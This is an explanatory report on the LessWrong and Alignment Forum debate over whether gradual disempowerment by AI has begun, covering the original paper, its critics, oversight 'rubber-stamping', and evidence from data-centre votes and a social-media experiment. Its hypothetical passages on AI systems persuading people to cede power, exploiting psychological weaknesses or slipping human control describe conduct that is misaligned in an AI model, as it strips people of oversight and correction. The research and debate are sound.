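# The LessWrong and Alignment Forum debate over whether gradual disempowerment has already begun

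## The argument, and what would count as an early sign

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud coined the term in their January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. In most earlier accounts of an AI catastrophe, a system outwits its makers and quickly takes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower route. Firms, governments and audiences replace people with machines one decision at a time, for ordinary reasons of cost and quality, and at some point people can no longer steer the result.

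That forecast led people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk, to ask whether today's companies, bureaucracies, recommendation feeds and AI race are early signs of the process or familiar failures in systems that people still run. The two sides often agree on the facts of a case but disagree about whether it is an example of gradual disempowerment.

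### How the argument runs

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that large social systems today broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that this will last. People keep these systems in line partly by steering them deliberately, through voting, buying and refusing to buy. The systems also stay in line because they depend on people, which they call implicit alignment. A company needs workers; a state needs taxpayers, soldiers, and clerks willing to carry out its orders; and a culture needs living people to pass it on.

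If AI does the work and the thinking more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people for either. People's deliberate controls over those institutions then weaken too, and the argument relies heavily on this less obvious effect. Most people spend what they earn, so a person without a wage has little influence as a consumer. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens representation. Tom Davidson, a researcher who rejects much of the argument, says in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the paper makes a great point about culture. Cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, but that constraint no longer applies once human labour is obsolete.

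A commenter under the paper's forum post made the economic part of the argument more precise. Labour's share of income can fall without making households poorer, if the whole economy grows faster than the share falls. But the fraction of all spending that reflects human preferences would shrink, and the commenter thought the argument still held in that form.

The argument that this could end in catastrophe rests on two further claims. The first is that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The second is that the systems affect one another. For example, if voters ask the state to protect human jobs, firms that gain from automation can use their growing wealth to lobby the state and shape public opinion. If the state gives way, those firms grow richer still. Kulveit and colleagues treat extinction as a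 plausible outcome because people would eventually be unable to get the resources they need to live. They also hold that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this outcome, a claim that Davidson and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt both dispute.

The argument makes few claims about the present, which serves mainly as the baseline from which things get worse. Some incentives already work against people's interests. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or other resource revenue instead of taxing its people's work, and so has less reason to answer to them. But Kulveit and colleagues also write that implicit alignment is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". If nobody has seen it absent, a present-day case can't show the whole process, and could at most show that some institution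 has come to depend less on people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in general, argues that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans lose influence. A present-day case could therefore be a real first stage and the forecast could still fail, because AI progress stopped or people reacted.

### Where the debate happened

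LessWrong is a public forum that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality. The Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Posts there also appear on LessWrong.

The paper was posted on 30 January 2025. On 2 February, Kulveit followed it with "Shell Games and Flinches", a post about the ways people avoid the argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz soon wrote it up in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which includes the strong claim that "memeplexes/superagents", roughly clusters of ideas and institutions with a momentum of their own, are to a large extent developing advanced AI today. Davidson's post came later in 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also published the argument as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, under the blunter title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk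 from Gradual Disempowerment*.

The 2026 follow-ups focus more on whether the process has started. About a year after the paper, one of its authors published *Ten Different Ways of Thinking About Gradual Disempowerment*, partly because the concept and the argument for it still seemed mixed together. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, also on LessWrong, treats disempowerment as already under way. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the hopeful premise at the start of the argument.

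### Three things an early sign could be

Someone who calls a present-day case an early sign may be making any of three claims. The first is only that the case resembles the predicted process, in that people are losing influence over something. The second is that it shares the mechanism, meaning that an institution treats people worse because it now needs them less. The third is that the case helps cause the later process, whatever is driving the case itself. This report uses "early sign" in the second sense unless otherwise noted.

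Resemblance to gradual disempowerment is weak evidence that the process has begun. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* counts as disempowerment any loss of causal influence by people, or by values they endorse, over decisions and the future. This includes authoritarian regimes and arms races, but also patents, national school curricula and job applicants having to study for longer than the job requires. Its "mild preview" of the AI future consists of chatbot addiction, extreme wealth, automated surveillance, military drones, and recommendation algorithms and AI accounts on social media. Some of these involve AI and some do not, and the post describes its map of causes as largely intuitive. Under a definition this wide, disempowerment has certainly begun, and it began before there were computers.

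*Ten Different Ways* acknowledges that it has the same problem. One could argue, according to the post, that the process is already occurring through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which leaves it unclear how far back to go. Another item on the list treats the whole process as a continuation of evolution. Saying that the process is under way means less the earlier its start is placed.

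A shared mechanism is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that the institution's need for people fell, that it became less responsive to people, and that the first change caused the second. Suppose an insurer replaces half its claims staff with software, and customers then find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. If the clerks who left used to bend the rules for callers in obvious trouble, this would be a loss of implicit alignment, as the theory predicts. But the insurer may always have wanted to pay fewer claims and have now found a cheap way to do it, or it may have no serious competitor. It also still needs its remaining staff, its customers' premiums, and courts and regulators run by people. While those dependencies remain, implicit alignment still operates and the harm happens despite it, and an older explanation, such as weak competition, will nearly always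 be available.

Rentier states, such as oil states, make a better test because governments differ in how much they rely on their people's work. If the governments that rely on it least are also the least accountable, that supports the link between need and responsiveness. It would not show that AI has weakened the link anywhere. The test is also limited because even an oil state needs people to work as soldiers and officials.

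Better measurement might help, but the field does not have it yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses of control would be subtle, and that people might not detect them until after they had ceded authority. It calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even within the narrow field of military AI, and suggests that long-run studies could then detect it early. Kulveit and colleagues include a related problem in their research agenda, which is how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. Without that distinction, a count of automated jobs or decisions is weak evidence of whether disempowerment has begun.

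The causal claim is the easiest of the three to overlook, and it may be the most useful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, distinguishes "situational" disempowerment from a structural, more permanent kind. Deferring to a chatbot counts as situational disempowerment only when it leaves someone with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically theirs. The study then describes how the first kind could lead to the second. Teams of people and AI might produce work whose values differ systematically from those of people working alone, and might still outcompete them by being faster or more capable. Important economic and cultural work would then drift away from human values. This last step is a conditional forecast, although the conversations themselves are evidence about the present. A case of situational disempowerment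 could therefore matter a great deal even if every institution still depends on people.

### Did institutions ever look after people?

The argument assumes that being needed has protected people. David Manheim, who works on AI risk, questioned this in a comment on the paper's forum post. He broadly accepted the argument but thought it overlooked a long-standing trend of people losing out to bureaucracies and corporations. If AI merely continues that trend, it is unclear what makes the risk from AI distinct.

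Duvenaud replied that AI removes the need to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run those bureaucracies and corporations. He conceded that dependence on people had never put a firm limit on how badly an institution could treat them, but said it gave them some bargaining power. Manheim thought this was incomplete, because companies are also held back by the need to persuade people to act for them, by the risk that those people will expose wrongdoing, and by the law, which can punish it. A co-author of the paper answered that they had meant to include these limits, since a bureaucracy that runs on people can do only what people can think of and are willing to carry out.

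They were closer by then, but they still disagreed. Manheim thought that people had benefited from these systems even though the systems were poorly aligned with them, and that the paper was wrong to describe the systems as largely aligned until now. An economy that maximises output can raise living standards for a long time and then, as inequality grows, diverge from what a democracy is meant to deliver. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related argument. The original paper's framework relies on there being enough existing alignment for societies to correct their mistakes, so if the paper overestimates that alignment, everything built on the framework needs to be re-examined.

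Duvenaud's answer identifies what would be new about AI, but it also makes it harder to say that the process has already begun. If what is new is that institutions can do without people, then a company that mistreats workers it still depends on shows only that being needed was weak protection to begin with. History suggests that it has given people some protection, but not reliably. In the thread under Davidson's post, a defender of the paper argued that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and credited this to people's economic usefulness. Yet communist states also needed workers, and they killed millions of their own people, as *Ten Different Ways* notes in its own defence of the argument.

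A commenter called Dagon questioned the premise by asking why modern economies support so many people who are not needed. If usefulness protects people, retired people and those too ill to work should be faring much worse than they are. Another commenter made a similar point about the idle rich, who supply neither labour nor thought and have done well for centuries.

The paper's framework offers a partial answer. Pensioners vote, hold legal claims and have children who work, and courts enforce rich people's property rights. These people can get by without being useful because others in their society are useful, and its institutions developed around that fact. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post, writing on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

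This rescues the argument, but it also concedes that votes, property and affection can support a very large number of people who aren't useful, as long as something sustains those arrangements. Whether the arrangements would survive once almost nobody was useful is an open question. The example of today's pensioners can't settle it, because there are still workers around them.

### Passing the burden

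Kulveit's "Shell Games and Flinches" describes how people respond when asked what would sustain those arrangements. Asked how people will live once AI does the work, they say the government will tax the machines and share out the money. Asked why a government that no longer needs its citizens would do that, they point to voters and shared values. If AI produces most of the culture that forms those values, they say, people will still have the money to choose what they watch and read, so the answer depends on the economy again. Kulveit compares this to a shell game, the street trick in which the pea is always under another cup. The flinch is the related habit of turning away from the conclusion when they start to see it.

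This argument answers one kind of objection. Anyone who relies on the state to repair the economy has to explain what would keep the state serving people's interests when AI removes the need for people there too. The same change affects all three systems, so none of them can be assumed safe.

Systems that support one another do not necessarily fail, and most stable societies are made up of such systems. In the comments under his own post, Davidson asked why the economy, the state and culture, if they reinforce one another and start out good, would not keep one another good. Feedback can amplify good changes as well as bad ones. To establish the bad outcome, "Gradual Disempowerment" needs to show that the loss of human usefulness outweighs everything that pulls the other way, including people's strong wish to keep what they have.

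Another commenter, under the original post, expected power to concentrate in a few hands but doubted that people as a whole would lose it. One of the paper's authors replied that he or she could imagine serious disempowerment even if the commenter's assumptions about the world mostly held, and expected the assumption about AI rights to start breaking down first. The commenter still could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and asked for a simple, even cartoonish story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems, not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Kulveit's charge does not apply to this objection, because the commenter is not relying on the state or culture to prevent disempowerment, but claims that whoever owns the machines will use them to stay in charge.

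## Companies and governments: are the people at the top in control?

The owners of AI can use it to stay in charge only if they are in charge now. Most critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* assume that they are. Kulveit doesn't, and much of his disagreement with them is about how companies and states work even without AI.

### Leaders and their advisers

In a comment on the paper's forum post, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment could happen if researchers achieve single-single alignment and aligned systems cost hardly more than unaligned ones. Single-single alignment means that one AI system reliably does what one person or principal wants. Greenblatt expects the people who run organisations to keep explicit control of them, ask their AI systems for advice, and refuse arrangements that would disempower them. For example, if an AI adviser warns a chief executive that a new planning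 system will take the company out of her hands within five years, she can decline to install it. Greenblatt does worry that a few people will use AI to grab power from everyone else, but he thinks this is a different problem from the one the paper describes and needs different remedies.

Kulveit replied that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions more than they direct them. A prime minister, for example, has to hold her party together, keep lenders calm and win the next election, and she can pursue her own goals only as far as those demands allow. A chief executive who decides that the company is big enough may soon lose the job. On this view, an adviser loyal to the leader doesn't help much, because the leader was never free to act on the advice.

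This is a fair description of high office, but the pressures on a prime minister come mostly from other people. She has less power than her title suggests because the state depends on so many people, which is an example of implicit alignment. So Kulveit's point weakens Greenblatt's forecast but doesn't show that gradual disempowerment has begun. By the paper's account, a leader whom nobody could constrain would be more worrying.

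In the same thread, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued both sides of whether leaders would ask for good advice at all. His hopeful case, which is close to Greenblatt's, is that people don't want disasters, so they will ask their AI what is coming and what they can do about it, including how to coordinate with others. His gloomy case, which he calls a law of conservation of wisdom, is that an AI whose job is to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom that those people lack.

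One of Byrnes's examples is the officials who blocked COVID testing. Experts could have told them that this was a mistake, but only if they had asked. An official who has already taken a public position, or who gets blamed for one kind of error and not another, has reasons not to ask. Officials might not consult an AI adviser for the same reasons, which is a gap in Greenblatt's picture. But the example doesn't show people losing control, because the officials had the power to stop the tests and used it.

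Byrnes also argued that an AI can be aligned with what someone wants and that person can still end up ruined, because people want things that conflict. Someone may want to be safe in twenty years but also want not to cause trouble or question a cherished belief today. An AI that honours the wish about today is still doing what its user wants, even if the user ends up miserable or dead. And when a choice has one good consequence and one bad one, the AI can change what the person prefers just by making one of them more vivid.

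Developers could build AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes saw the appeal but noted that the wisdom would then come from the developers, that people who aren't yet wise would decide whether to use such a system, and that it would steer its users by design. He left the question open. Another participant thought the damage would be limited, because people who ignore good AI advice lose influence while those who take it keep theirs. This argument borrows from the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned rival does. If only 1% of people listened properly, humans might end up with 1% of the control they could have had. The participant correctly regarded this as a one-time, partial loss, but losing 99% of that control is close to what the paper warns about.

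In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors conceded that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad ones. In reply, Davidson distinguished between AI advisers failing to warn people that everybody will die and failing to warn them that the future will be much worse than it could have been. He found the second more plausible.

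It is also unclear which failure the paper predicts. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* couldn't tell whether it predicts that most people will never get an AI that represents them, or that people will lose out even if everyone has one. Byrnes's argument supports the more pessimistic possibility. If most people never get such an AI, the people who do could remain powerful, and the result would be power concentration.

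There may be a way to test whether someone in charge is really deciding. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests looking for "rubber-stamping" by sending a human overseer examples they ought to flag and counting how many get through. A commenter replied that this would miss overseers who notice a problem but don't act because they fear liability or their organisation is slow. The proposal is about people who approve AI decisions, but the same test would work on a minister who signs papers. Without a count from before AI arrived, a high failure rate wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

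### Shareholders who don't know what they own

Fabien Roger, the commenter who asked for a cartoonish story in which power ends up with AI systems, assumed that the owners of capital will still be human, will know what their AI is doing, and will be able to use it for something else if they dislike the results. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the paper, replied that he had very little sense of what his own stocks were doing. He had the impression that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies either. He also thought that some politicians already leave in place systems that have bad consequences.

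Roger accepted the point about ignorance but didn't think it mattered much. He argued that companies don't act very differently from how their shareholders want, and that people are happy to buy shares, which are among the best investments. Rich shareholders can fund whatever they like, whether that is art or filling the world with happy lizards. He therefore thought that if Douglas's assumptions came true, AI would run the companies, but shareholders would still own them and receive most of the surplus. For the rich to lose out as well, something else would have to go wrong, and the most plausible cause he could think of was a very aggressive anti-capitalist state.

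Economists would call what Douglas noticed a principal-agent problem, which is the gap between what someone (the principal) wants and what the person, firm or system acting for them (the agent) does. It arises because the agent usually knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different. Shareholders deal with it by tying managers' pay to the share price, hiring auditors, electing directors and, if all else fails, selling their shares. They don't need to understand the business to do this, only to see whether it makes money, so Douglas can know nothing about his stocks and still collect the dividends. On this reading, his ignorance is an old and fairly manageable problem, and isn't a sign of anything new.

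This reading assumes a principal who has wants of their own and can dismiss the agent, but in a large company that person can be hard to find. The chief executive answers to a board, the board to investment funds, and the funds to savers who may never have heard of the company. The executive, the board and the funds are all acting for someone else, so it's possible that nobody chose the company's direction. This is closer to what Kulveit means than a story about disloyal managers.

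Calling it a principal-agent problem also doesn't explain why the gap stays as small as Roger says it is. The remedies for that problem all depend on people, such as auditors who refuse to sign, as do the limits on companies that Manheim raised with Duvenaud. If AI takes over those people's jobs, the remedies could get weaker, but they could also get stronger, because an AI that was loyal to shareholders would be a better agent than any manager they have hired. Davidson expects roughly the latter. He sees no reason why competition should push owners out, since he could compete by letting his AI systems make him as much money as possible without oversight.

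In the thread under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a participant writing on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. Ordinary people were missing some of the biggest gains from AI, and the participant suspected that this was mostly a side effect of consumer protection and of rules that discourage companies from going public. Another commenter answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they give AI no advantage over humans. The participant thought that the few AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and quickly build on their advantage. The commenter didn't see why they would do so faster than people with the same access and their own AI help.

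Davidson concluded that the rules favour the people who are allowed to invest, at the expense of everybody else, human or AI. That seems right. Most of the evidence about shareholders likewise shows some people getting ahead of others, as Roger had predicted.

### The king's revenue service

Davidson accepts much of the argument about states, and agrees that power could concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials without a coup. But he can't see how those people would lose power themselves. There are few leading states and AI companies, and he says "dozens of people" control them. If AI is aligned, each of these people can have a truthful, superintelligent assistant that warns them if they are heading for catastrophe. Few people need to agree, and they will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation.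 In the worst case, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems fight, and later take charge of whatever those systems had won. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power this way despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit thinks that this is "really not how the world works". He argues that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation is often more its servant than its principal. He gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The tax authority still acts in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over the money. Kulveit asks Davidson why people with formal power should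 go on having real power.

He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state in general, officials will end up rubber-stamping its decisions and no human will have real power. If it serves one person, such as the president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects that both the American state and its citizens would fight that. Safeguards that stop a president from controlling the government's AI could therefore also leave no human in control of it.

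Davidson asked what would make the AI loyal to the state rather than to the people in office, and why those people wouldn't foresee this and change its goals. He added that if the AI does follow the state's formal goals, those include protecting its people. Kulveit's dilemma doesn't answer this, because it leaves out ordinary arrangements between its two options, in which a legislature sets the goals and courts check them.

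One commenter objected to the crown example because British kings didn't lose power smoothly or subtly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who gave up most royal powers. The American colonies broke away by force, and Louis XVI was beheaded too. British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully only after they had seen what could happen if they resisted. In the equivalent AI story, AI systems would violently overthrow some governments and the others would then surrender without a fight, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

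The same commenter conceded that a quieter process had played some part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to give the people more power. AI writers might likewise persuade humans to give AIs more power. But the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty, and AI could make wit easy to produce. The commenter thought that even if people on the human side paid for only 1% of the AI producing content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest.

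Another commenter argued that medieval kings never had the power they claimed. They depended on landowners and nobles, who put up with a king because his court let them settle disputes with relatively little bloodshed. When later kings gained that power, this reason for having a king disappeared.

Kulveit's narrower claim still holds, since the tax authority shows that an institution's official name is a poor guide to who makes its decisions. But the king's power went to Parliament, and so to other people, which means the history is not a precedent for humans losing power altogether. Those people could take power because kings needed their taxes and military service. If anything, this supports the paper's premise that being needed gives people leverage.

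One of the paper's authors offered Davidson an argument that doesn't depend on kings. Leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Each leader who takes the deal puts pressure on the rest to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to divide the gains, with no clearly correct way to do so. Davidson had already made part of this case himself. In trying to build the strongest version of the paper's argument, he replaced his few dozen people with hundreds of senior lab staff, officials and owners who distrust one another, and noted that a democracy's checks and balances would make it harder for them to coordinate. The disagreement then depends largely on how many people have to agree, and today's institutions give some support to both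 the few dozen and the hundreds.

### Could a majority switch off a data centre?

Most people are not among the dozens or hundreds Davidson describes. For them, one LessWrong commenter suggested, the word "disempowerment" implies losing control that people have now, but nobody has spelled out what that control is. At the extreme, control would mean that whatever all of humanity chose would happen. People already lack much weaker forms of it. If most citizens of a liberal democracy want a particular company to turn off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model, they can't reliably make it happen, because the law protects the company. Even a supermajority can't do it reliably, and certainly not quickly. The commenter thought critics of gradual disempowerment had a reasonable point that power was already in few hands and companies already ignored laws, and that so far this had little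 to do with AI.

One respondent disputed the last part, saying that AI had made a difference over the past couple of years, and for longer if one includes earlier technology for processing information and modelling people, which helps turn money into influence. The respondent gave algorithmic trading and marketing as possible examples, but called this subjective. Unlike Duvenaud, the respondent saw disempowerment as the continuation of an old trend. The commenter answered that the trend was a couple of decades old at most, unless one counted technology of every kind, and had held only in narrow circumstances in the West even then.

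The two differed only slightly, but the continuation view changes what to look for. Software that makes advertising or lobbying more effective gives money an advantage over votes. This can happen even when companies and governments need people as much as ever, so the mechanism is different from the one in the paper.

Another commenter thought that supermajorities could get their way if they cared a lot, because members of Congress who share their voters' view can pass a law, and laws can do a great deal. In this commenter's view, the supermajorities that fail are mostly those that leave out the powerful, which reflects unequal power among humans rather than a collective loss of it. The original commenter replied that this argument depended mostly on the powerful, that power could shift quickly to superintelligent AI, and that most people had already lost control. The last claim is about inequality,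 however, and would be just as true without AI.

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limiting development in 40 of them, as Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums, and some zoning and approval rules. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four proposals to rezone land for development. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

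These votes are good evidence that local majorities can still stop something a rich industry wants. They don't answer the commenter's question, because they were about building data centres, not shutting them down. According to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), Ohio accounted for 21 of the measures and has more than 200 data centres in operation. None of the measures ordered an operating data centre to close. A poll Trapnell cites found 71% of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban, but that too was on new construction.

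North Dakota State University (NDSU 2026) describes a dispute over a $1.9 billion data centre in Williston, North Dakota, which a developer began building in 2022, 800 feet from the nearest home. The cooling fans ran day and night, and residents' electricity bills went up to pay for extra transmission. Neighbours sued over the noise. In 2023 the elected county commissioners voted unanimously to ask the utility to cut off the power, but the vote was only a request.

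The laws that shield a running business from a hostile majority can make the public look weak, but they are older than AI, and people made them partly to protect one another. The public can still change those laws, though slowly, so it is far from what *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) calls permanent disempowerment, in which humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the direction of civilisation at all. The post does list ways this could happen even if AIs can be shut down. Shutting them down might cost too much, or people might never coordinate well enough to do it.

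The local votes provide little evidence about either danger. Voters complained mainly about water, electricity, land and noise, which a town can deal with by keeping data centres out. A town has much less control over the AI itself. Voters in Conneaut, Ohio, approved a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, but a company can still run a model in another town.

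## Recommendation feeds and automated decisions: do people still choose?

People may be able to stop using a system even if they can't vote to end it. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees, are a good test of this because nobody has to use them.

Social media companies want advertising revenue and returning users, but those goals are too broad for software to use when choosing what to show someone at a given moment. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, most platforms therefore rank posts by engagement, meaning users' moment-to-moment behaviour. The software predicts how likely a user is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The choice of target greatly affects what users see. YouTube used to rank videos by predicted clicks, which filled the site with sexualised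 thumbnails, and in 2012 it switched to expected watch time.

It is unclear who a recommendation feed acts for. The user wants something worth watching, the advertiser wants the user's attention, the company wants the advertiser's money, and shareholders want a return, even if they have little say in how the company is run. A feed that keeps someone up until two in the morning is bad for the user but may be good for the other three. Harm to users therefore does not by itself show that people have lost control of the feed.

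### Do people learn to resist?

Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI already exploits psychological weaknesses, and gives TikTok as an example. But he expects a counter-pressure, because people who fall for such products will visibly do badly and lose status and money, while people who choose what helps them flourish will do well and others will copy them. He also thinks that even if AI supplies most culture, people will have most of the money and so will dominate demand. He doesn't regard this argument as conclusive.

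Kulveit replied that the argument treats what people want as fixed. Economists usually take preferences as given, but culture forms them, so a large enough supplier of culture also shapes what consumers ask for. His example was a set of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan, that he said often influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter. The people behind them have almost no economic power and live mainly on what their posts earn. Kulveit claimed that they still influence the thinking of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

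Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, which weakens the analogy. He also suggested that any ideas that were bad for Musk had probably reduced his influence, which would be consistent with the counter-pressure. If an idea kept its believers on their phones all day, few people would want to imitate them.

Kulveit offered no evidence of how far these accounts had changed Musk's mind. If Kulveit is right about them, the case is a problem for Davidson, because Musk controls the platform and they influenced him anyway. It is also a case of people influencing another person for money, under payment rules that the platform could change.

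The participant who answered on Kulveit's behalf asked why, if human ownership is such a safeguard, people already farm clickbait. Many owners would tell their AI to make money by whatever means worked. Others would simply hold shares in a firm like the imaginary "Clickbait Spam-maxxing Twitter AI bot corp", which would compete to produce the clickbaitiest content. This is a good reply to the point about ownership, though clickbait is a very old kind of market failure. It is an externality, a harm to readers from the deal between a website and its advertisers, and it affects readers the same way whether or not the website's owners are human.

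The commenter who thought pro-human content could compete with only 1% of the funding was more hopeful. That argument assumes engagement has a ceiling. Once both sides are close to it, extra money buys very little, and the pro-human content wins if people find it more appealing. But that preference would have to show up in what people click on and watch, because an engagement-trained feed can learn only from that. If someone watches one video to the end and later wishes they had watched the other, the feed still learns to favor the first.

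The July 2026 LessWrong post that calls recommendation algorithms and chatbot addiction a "mild preview" is closer to Davidson's view than that phrase suggests. It describes markets repeatedly finding new ways to exploit people, after which regulation, habits and rival products catch up, much as diets and training regimes followed unhealthy food. Its main concern is that this correction might come too late if a whole society replaced human company with AI companions within a few years. The post also suggests that ideas could one day evolve mainly among AI systems. Such ideas could harm people as badly as a virus adapted to another species, because their spread wouldn't depend on people. This is a forecast, as today's feeds still learn from human viewers.

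### Scripts, scores and who holds the power

Krueger, who co-wrote the original paper, commented under its forum post that today's world is highly dysfunctional, listing corruption, coercion and coordination failures among other problems, and said he expected AI to make them worse. Greenblatt agreed that such failures exist but thought they mostly move power inefficiently between people, and he didn't see how they would give power to anything non-human. Krueger replied that they already do, because bureaucracies and automated decision-making systems gain power. He said people had to put up with stupid automated systems long before modern AI. He added that this wasn't his main claim and that he had mentioned the failures chiefly as signs of how badly the world functions.

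By power, Greenblatt means control over how the profits are ultimately spent, and he is happy for AI to make the decisions. Krueger means making the decisions themselves. Suppose a council uses a scoring program to reject housing applications, and the clerk at the desk can't override it. Persuading the clerk no longer helps the applicant, so Krueger is right that neither of them decides. But the council keeps the money it saves, and the councillors could scrap the program next year. By Greenblatt's measure, power has moved from some people to others rather than to the program. The example would count against him only if the councillors found that they couldn't go back, perhaps because nobody left on the staff knew how to assess an application by hand.

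Krueger argues in *Ten Different Ways of Thinking About Gradual Disempowerment* that information technology encourages organisations to standardise their work. Customer-service scripts and standard operating procedures are cheap and reliable largely because they leave workers with less to decide, and the accompanying metrics always miss something that matters. He worried about this before he learned about deep learning in 2012, and notes that it can happen "even with stupid AI". Smarter AI could exercise better judgement, but organisations would then be tempted to put it in charge of more. This plausibly explains how the clerk lost her discretion, although a printed script would have limited her in much the same way.

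Those scripts are about as close as the forum debate gets to software that manages workers, and participants say almost nothing about programs that assign warehouse tasks, set delivery routes or rate drivers. The July 2026 post comes nearest, describing universities where cameras record how many students have their heads up and log the teacher's gestures, verbal tics and use of "sensitive keywords". Some of these universities show the results live on a screen beside the blackboard. The gap is surprising because managed work is one of the few places where researchers could check the paper's mechanism directly. They could compare workplaces before and after the software arrived to see whether employers treated workers worse once they needed less judgement from them.

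### What students would pay to leave together

The forum's argument about feeds predates the paper. In 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the most widely read arguments that recommender systems are addictive or trap people in filter bubbles, and found them unconvincing. He dismissed the documentary *The Social Dilemma* in a few lines because he expected it to list problems without weighing harms against benefits. He criticised at greater length a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, who is associated with the film. The interviewer had pointed out that WhatsApp has also had bad effects, even though it has no adverts or recommender system, which suggests that the cause may lie elsewhere. Shah thought Harris never answered this.

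A commenter objected that companies spend billions on keeping people on their platforms, which seemed reason enough for concern. Shah replied that this was a reason to raise the hypothesis but not to conclude it was true. He wanted randomised trials and observational studies.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran an experiment that meets part of this demand. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers had money behind them, since the researchers would later make some students real offers and hold them to the prices they had named. Students first priced leaving alone, then leaving when the other participants at their university had also been asked to leave for money. Finally, they priced a deactivation that would cover every participant on campus, themselves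 included. The average answers from current users were:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average user wanted to be paid to quit the app alone but would pay to have everyone quit. In the last condition, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They also tested map apps, which students valued positively even when everyone would lose them, so the result doesn't just reflect a general dislike of phones or technology companies.

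The exact figures are less certain. The researchers would carry out the group deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations, so doubt about the plan probably didn't create the effect. In their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that only 33% of TikTok users said in a survey that they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who valued it negatively when money was involved. They also caution that college students don't represent all users.

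The experiment is a problem for Davidson's counter-pressure, which depends on individuals who resist and are seen to do well. A student who leaves alone expects to lose out. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The experiment measured what students expected, not what happened after they left, so some might leave and do well anyway. But it shows that people can keep demanding something they would rather nobody had, so human demand is a weaker safeguard for culture than Davidson suggests.

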